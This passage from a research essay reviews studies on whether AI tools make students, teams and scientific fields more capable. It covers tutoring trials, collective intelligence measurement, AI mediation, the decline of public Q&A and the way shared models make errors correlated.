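GPT Tutor's hints prevented most of the harm that GPT Base did. But students who used GPT Tutor didn't become better at mathematics than students who had practiced by themselves, even though they did far better during practice. Rotter and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with 105 university students in Spain. Students who could consult a chatbot during reading tasks only when an algorithm allowed it learned more than those with unlimited access, but not significantly more than those with no chatbot.

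Hints can also help students less than immediate answers do. Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some immediately received the correct answer with an explanation, while others received encouragement, prompts and hints before seeing the answer. The students who got the answer immediately scored higher on a later test, although the others felt more encouraged and independent.

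These results are compatible if it matters whether a student has already tried the problem. Cao's students received feedback on work they had submitted, so they could use the answer to correct their attempt. Students with GPT Base could ask for the answer before trying the problem. A worked solution is useful to someone who knows where they got stuck, but someone who hasn't started may only copy it.

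Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this idea more directly, and their results don't support it. They asked 97 graduate students to write hints that would help someone debug a program. Some could consult GPT-4 at any time, while others could see its hints only after submitting their own. Students who had to try first wrote better hints with less irrelevant detail, but the groups did not differ significantly on a later test. The study was small enough to have missed a modest benefit. Requiring an attempt may have another use. Islam and colleagues (2026) found that students who had to answer before consulting AI rated it as less credible than students who could use it freely. This finding is tentative because the study had only 42 students, and a lower rating helps only if the students had been trusting the AI too much.

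Some of the clearer gains have come from changing the lesson along with the tool. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 pupils took part in an eight-week trial in which teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons. Pupils worked in pairs toward goals the teacher had set, used prepared prompts and discussed the work as a class. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Pupils who were already stronger gained more. Google helped run the trial of its own product, and the design can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the pairs, prompts and discussions.

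Chung and colleagues (2026) isolated one such change. For five months, 770 Taiwanese high school students learned programming with an AI tutor. Half got practice problems in an order that adapted to how they worked, and the other half got them in a fixed order. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI. Both groups used the same tutor, so the gain came from better organized practice.

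Users also differ in how well they use AI. In Anand and Idan's (2026) study of 179 undergraduates, ChatGPT raised knowledge scores overall, and students who were better at writing prompts and checking the output gained the most. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted the gain. The study did not show that teaching these skills would give students the same advantage.

Koon sees an opportunity in AI being present while people work. Courses in critical thinking have long had trouble with transfer, because people learn a principle in class and then fail to use it on a real decision. A tool could suggest the principle when it applies, for instance by prompting people to consider what evidence would count against a plan. A test without the tool could show whether they go on to consider that question by themselves.

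### The precedent of calculators and writing

People who defend relying on AI often point out that earlier tools raised the same fears. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. Writing may have weakened memory, but it also let people build arguments too long to hold in their heads, and hardly anyone would give it up to remember better. On this view, AI could free people from routine mental work for something more valuable. Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) accepts that handing mental work to AI can give students more room to explore ideas, but warns that it can also let them skip the struggle that helps them learn.

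Calculators are a closer precedent. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) pooled 79 school studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils could even improve theirs. The exception was fourth grade, where regular use seemed to hold back basic skills. The overall result therefore depended on pupils still being taught arithmetic and having learned enough of it before they relied on calculators.

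A calculator takes over arithmetic, one low level of the capability hierarchy. A pupil using one to work out how many buses a school trip needs still has to decide what to divide by what, and what to do with the remainder. A chatbot can answer the whole question, and a pupil who uses it that way practices neither the arithmetic nor the reasoning above it.

The calculator analogy also fails when the user has to check the tool's work. A calculator almost never makes a mistake, and a rough estimate catches most of the user's typing errors. AI makes mistakes that look like good work, and finding them can take the same skill that the user has stopped practicing. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did worst on debugging, the skill they would need to find errors in the assistant's code.

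If a tool makes *e* errors in every 100 answers and its user catches a share *c* of them, the number left is

*e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose the tool makes 10 errors. A skilled user who catches 80 percent of them leaves 2, and a user who catches only 40 percent because their skill has faded leaves 6. If a better tool makes only 3 errors, the less skilled user leaves 1.8, slightly fewer than the skilled user left with the old tool. Better tools can therefore make up for lost skill, which is the best defense of letting some skills go. This defense is weaker if the remaining errors are subtle, because the less skilled user is least likely to catch those. It also doesn't help a doctor who has to see the next patient without the tool.

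*When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) proposes judging each task by whether a qualified person can inspect the output and spot a failure, whether someone can correct an error before it does serious harm, and what happens if the decision is wrong. By these criteria, the best tasks to delegate are usually frequent, routine and easy to check, but beginners often learn their trade on those same tasks. A law firm that gives all its simple contracts to AI may save money for years before it runs short of lawyers who can review a difficult one. The paper therefore recommends keeping some of this work for people, although a firm that pays to train a lawyer this way may lose that lawyer to a competitor.

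### Studies too short for Engelbart's prediction

Engelbart wrote that augmentation was "a way of life" rather than a set of "isolated clever tricks." Tools, methods and training would keep improving one another, which would take longer than a single session with a new tool.

Few studies last long enough to show whether using AI makes a person more capable. An earlier edition of the Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), gave a single 20-minute experiment as an example of the conditions in much of the research. By November there were more trials lasting about a semester, but Walker and colleagues still found no evidence on whether learning gains persist in the long term. In U.S. studies where students kept what they had gained with AI, the follow-up tests came three days to a week later.

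Longer trials alone would not show whether AI makes people more capable in the way Engelbart meant. A careful trial gives one group the tool and keeps the lessons, tasks and exam the same for everyone, so that only the tool can explain a difference. This is a good way to measure a tool's effect, but it rules out the changes in methods and training that Engelbart was counting on. An exam written for the old methods may also miss new abilities. If architects with AI learned to compare fifty designs instead of three, a drawing test would not show it.

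A two-year experiment with Khanmigo, an AI tutor, came closer. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 at 20 American schools, all of whom practiced mathematics on a computer. They separately varied whether pupils had the AI tutor and whether pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on or could advance more freely. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) lists the study in its references, and Walker and colleagues describe its results.

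Overall, the tutor slowed practice and did not improve what pupils knew later. Among pupils who had to get three answers in a row right, it improved answers to one practiced item but not wider learning. This small benefit appeared only when the method changed along with the tool, as Engelbart would have expected.

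## Whether AI makes groups more intelligent

Engelbart expected groups to gain more from augmentation than individuals would. Trials that test one student or worker at a time can't show whether he was right, because a group's performance also depends on how well its members share what they know, notice one another's mistakes and choose among their ideas. AI could make every member better at their own work while making the group worse at all three.

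### Measuring a group's intelligence

Engelbart never explained how to measure collective IQ. *Collective intelligence in teams* distinguishes two approaches in later research. Some researchers look for synergy, meaning people do better together than they would separately. Others give groups a series of tests, much as a psychologist tests a person, and check whether groups that do well on one also do well on the rest.

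Woolley, Chabris and colleagues took the second approach in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores, and the next largest for only 18 percent. The researchers called the first factor *c*, by analogy with *g*, the general factor in individual intelligence tests. When the groups then played checkers against a computer, *c* predicted their results fairly well (a correlation of 0.52), while the members' average intelligence did not significantly predict them. The researchers also found a dominant factor in a second study of 152 groups.

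Groups had a higher *c* if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and if no one dominated the conversation. These findings fit Engelbart's program, since they implied that a group could become more intelligent without recruiting smarter people. Woolley and colleagues also asked whether better electronic collaboration tools might raise *c*.

Other psychologists doubted that *c* existed. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reexamined six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that some groups had hardly tried and so did badly on everything, which would make scores on different tasks look related. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation.

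Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled the available studies and found a correlation of only 0.26 between *c* and performance on a separate task. Woolley and her collaborators had found *c* every time they looked for it, while independent researchers had always failed at least in part. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) analyzed 1,356 groups and found strong support for *c*, which was better predicted by how members worked together than by their individual skill. But *High-performing teams*, an independent study, found no significant link between collective intelligence and either turn-taking or reading emotions.

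Some groups are probably better than others across a range of tasks, but the original study seems to have overstated how well one number captures this. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalyzed the data on the 1,356 groups and now divide the factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning. This division may be more useful to a designer than a single number, because a tool could improve a group's memory without improving its reasoning.

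The main trials of AI in groups each use one kind of task. They can show that a group wrote a better proposal or advertisement, but not that it became more intelligent in Woolley's sense, which means performing better across many kinds of tasks.

### Teams with AI

The best-known trial took place at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) first described it in a working paper, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, and the journal version covers 791 employees. The employees spent a day proposing solutions, such as a new product or package, to real problems in their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs, each with one commercial specialist and one from research and development. About half of each group had a chatbot built on GPT-4. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing which had involved AI.

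| Who developed the proposal | Quality, compared with one person without AI | Chance of a top-10% proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | | 6% |
| Pair | 0.24 standard deviations higher | 10% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 higher | 8% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 higher | 15% |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. A manager with two employees could therefore have them work separately with AI and get two proposals of that quality instead of one. The evidence that AI improved the pairs is weaker. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, and more of their proposals were outstanding, but either difference could be due to chance.

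The trial also suggests that AI helped people more with producing ideas than with judging them. Everyone came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. The AI users still developed better ideas, because all five of theirs were better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been too agreeable, whereas a human partner raises objections. The employees were mostly strangers to their partners and worked together for only one day, so the trial provides little evidence about established teams.

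In other trials, adding more AI did not always improve a team's performance. In a laboratory experiment with 435 people in 122 teams, *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) found that teams with ChatGPT did better than teams without it, but that giving each member a separate chatbot was no better than giving the team one. *Building Regulation Capacity in Human-AI Collaborative Learning* (2026) found that, among 71 students working in groups of three, groups with AI performed no better than groups without it.

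Engelbart would have expected teams to need new methods as well as a new tool. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested one such method with 194 pairs of employees at the clothing company Gap. All the pairs had Microsoft's Copilot and 30 minutes to write a one-page plan. Half could work as they liked, while the other half had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. The pairs assigned this method wrote worse plans, and many never produced one.

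This was a poor test of the method, though, because only 37 people followed it as intended, 77 could not connect with their partners, and the two halves worked at different times of day. The trial still shows how easily the effort of coordinating can cancel a method's benefit, especially when people are using it for the first time.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could write and edit text, choose images and send messages. People with an AI partner produced 50 percent more advertisements each. Raters preferred the text from human-AI teams but the images from all-human teams. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them almost five million times, the two kinds of team did equally well overall.

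Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so Ju and Aral could not tell how much the agent added to what one person would have done. The result is good evidence that an AI partner can replace a human one on a short task, but that is different from making the team more intelligent.

### Helping people agree

Many groups have to settle what they want before they can solve a problem. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one that would win a vote based on those rankings. Members then wrote criticisms,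 which the system used to revise the statement.

In a study of 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 percent of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They also found the AI's statements clearer. The groups were less divided afterward, whereas people who only read one another's opinions were not. The researchers got similar results with a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's population.

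This is a modest advantage over the human mediators, who were study participants rather than professionals. But the system could be useful even if it only matched them, because a city could run thousands of such groups at once without finding thousands of mediators.

*Computation and Deliberation*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, accepts the results but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. In the experiments, people dealt with the mediator and did not talk to one another. Someone who argues with a neighbor about the voting age may learn why the neighbor cares, which a well-drafted statement can leave out. The AI's statements represented the majority's view better than the human mediators' statements did, but were no better at including the minority's view.

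The experiments measured agreement, and a group can agree on something false. Researchers could test whether mediation makes groups wiser by using questions whose answers will later be known, such as whether a new bus lane will shorten journeys. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that researchers have done little to measure how well language models perform such tasks, despite much speculation.

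### Who keeps the repository up to date?

Engelbart's scheme for collective IQ depended on a shared repository that people continually updated. Public question-and-answer sites are a partial example. When a programmer asks about an error on Stack Overflow, others answer, correct one another and vote, and the discussion stays online for everyone who later has the same problem. A chatbot trained on such discussions can often give the programmer an answer in seconds, but the exchange is private, so nobody else can learn from it or correct it.

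Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. The remaining posts received about the same ratings as before, so the decline was not limited to the worst questions. Activity has fallen much further since.

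Programmers who ask fewer questions do not necessarily know less, since each may get help sooner. The harm comes later, when a new programming tool appears and nobody has discussed its faults in public. Developers of language models can partly replace the lost discussions by training on manuals, code and private conversations, but then the company that runs the chatbot holds the knowledge, and other people cannot inspect or link to it. Training models mostly on text from earlier models is a poor substitute. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models trained this way over several generations first lose the rare cases. Keeping human writing in the training data largely prevents this, which is one reason it matters whether people keep producing it.

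Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, worries that if people everywhere accept reliable answers without asking for the reasons, fewer of them will understand claims well enough to check them. A society can rely on experts because somebody has done that checking. Hila's argument is philosophical and does not measure the effect, but the computer-checked proofs of 2026 show that a field can have a correct result before anyone has understood it.

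AI can also find people to contribute to a repository. In 2019, Nesta, a British research foundation, described WeFarm, a service on which more than a million farmers in Kenya and Uganda asked one another for advice. It handled over 40,000 questions and answers a day and used machine learning to send each question to farmers who were likely to know the answer. Nesta warned that automating volunteers' tasks could discourage them from contributing.

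A language model could do some of the work that made Engelbart's repository hard to maintain. It could file an engineer's warning about a cracking bracket, link it to the specification, and point out that an earlier discussion contradicts it. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) found some support for this idea in 1,482 simulated sessions of data analysis. Adding members to a team could make its results worse. Results improved, most clearly in teams of three, when the teams had a shared memory and a designated member had to approve certain actions. The human members were simulated too, so the experiment doesn't show that real colleagues would keep such a memory accurate or read it.

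### Better answers that are wrong in the same way

The most serious danger to groups is that everyone's work improves but becomes more alike. Suppose four engineers independently estimate the cost of a bridge at $80 million, $90 million, $115 million and $119 million, and it turns out to cost $100 million. Their estimates are wrong by $16 million on average, but the errors nearly cancel out, so the average estimate is $101 million.

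Now suppose each engineer consults the same AI model, which slightly overestimates the price of steel. Their new estimates are $108 million, $109 million, $111 million and $112 million. Each engineer is now closer to the truth, and the typical error has fallen to $10 million. But their average estimate is $110 million, so the group's error has grown from $1 million to $10 million.

The same thing can happen in large groups. If *n* people make errors of typical size *s*, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is

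*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*).

If 25 people make independent estimates that are each typically off by 10, their average is typically off by 2. If AI reduces each person's typical error to 6 but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, the average is typically off by 4.3. Adding more people hardly helps, because the average's typical error cannot fall below about 4.2.

In writing experiments, AI help has made people's work more alike. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with the option of asking a language model for ideas. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with, but those stories also resembled one another more. Ju and Aral found that advertising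 text was also more uniform when people worked with AI partners, particularly when they left more of the writing to the agent.

At Procter & Gamble, commercial specialists without AI tended to propose commercial ideas, and researchers tended to propose technical ones. With AI, this difference disappeared and each person's proposal became more balanced, which helps someone working alone. But a company that hires both kinds of specialist partly for their different ideas may lose some of that variety. The gap in quality between people's best and worst ideas did not shrink, but that measure doesn't show how much the ideas varied in content.

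### More science on fewer subjects

Science is a group effort to solve hard problems, and it shows a similar pattern. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But research with AI covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less.

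Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers toward subjects that already have plenty of data. Each scientist has good reason to go where the tools work best, even if science as a whole would benefit from someone studying a neglected question. The study can't prove that AI caused all of these differences, since ambitious scientists in well-funded fields may be more likely to use AI. Most of the papers it analyzed also predate today's AI agents, which might make it easier to work on subjects with little data, or might draw even more people to the subjects with plenty.

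Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists about their own work. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test ten, and with AI it thinks of fifteen and tests twelve. It tests more than before, but its backlog grows by three every month.

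A longer list can help a laboratory if it chooses the most promising hypotheses, but the Procter & Gamble employees became worse at choosing when they had AI. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) proposes that teams have a similar bottleneck, since their members may each work productively in private AI sessions but lack a shared way to evaluate the results.

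### Can groups get the variety back?

If the problem comes from everyone using the same model, a group could use several. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which players guess a hidden word and learn how close each guess is in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each new player saw the best guess so far. Some games had only human players, some had only AI players, and some had both.

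Games with only Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average score of 65. The model kept guessing words close to the best one so far, even when that word was a poor lead. Combining it with GPT-5.1 raised the average to 73, and combining it with people raised it to 88, so the second model helped about a third as much as people did. People also increased the variety of words guessed, but GPT-5.1 did not. Making Gemini's choices more random added some variety but did not improve its score.

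The mixed groups also beat the human groups on average, though the human groups had caught up by the last two rounds. The people tried more distant words and the AI searched near the promising ones, so each made up for the other's weakness. Guessing single words is much simpler than research or design, and both models are now out of date, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to that work or to newer models.

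Different models may also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A group that consults three leading models may therefore get much less than three independent opinions.

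A better interface might preserve variety even with a single model. It could ask each member for an estimate before showing the AI's, keep the original estimates visible, and point out where members disagree instead of merging their views. In Ju and Aral's experiment, people who kept their messages to the agent focused on the task wrote better advertisements without making them more alike. But nobody assigned them to communicate that way, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. A proper test would assign groups to different interfaces, give them several kinds of problem over some months, and measure the accuracy of their joint answers and the quality of each member's work.
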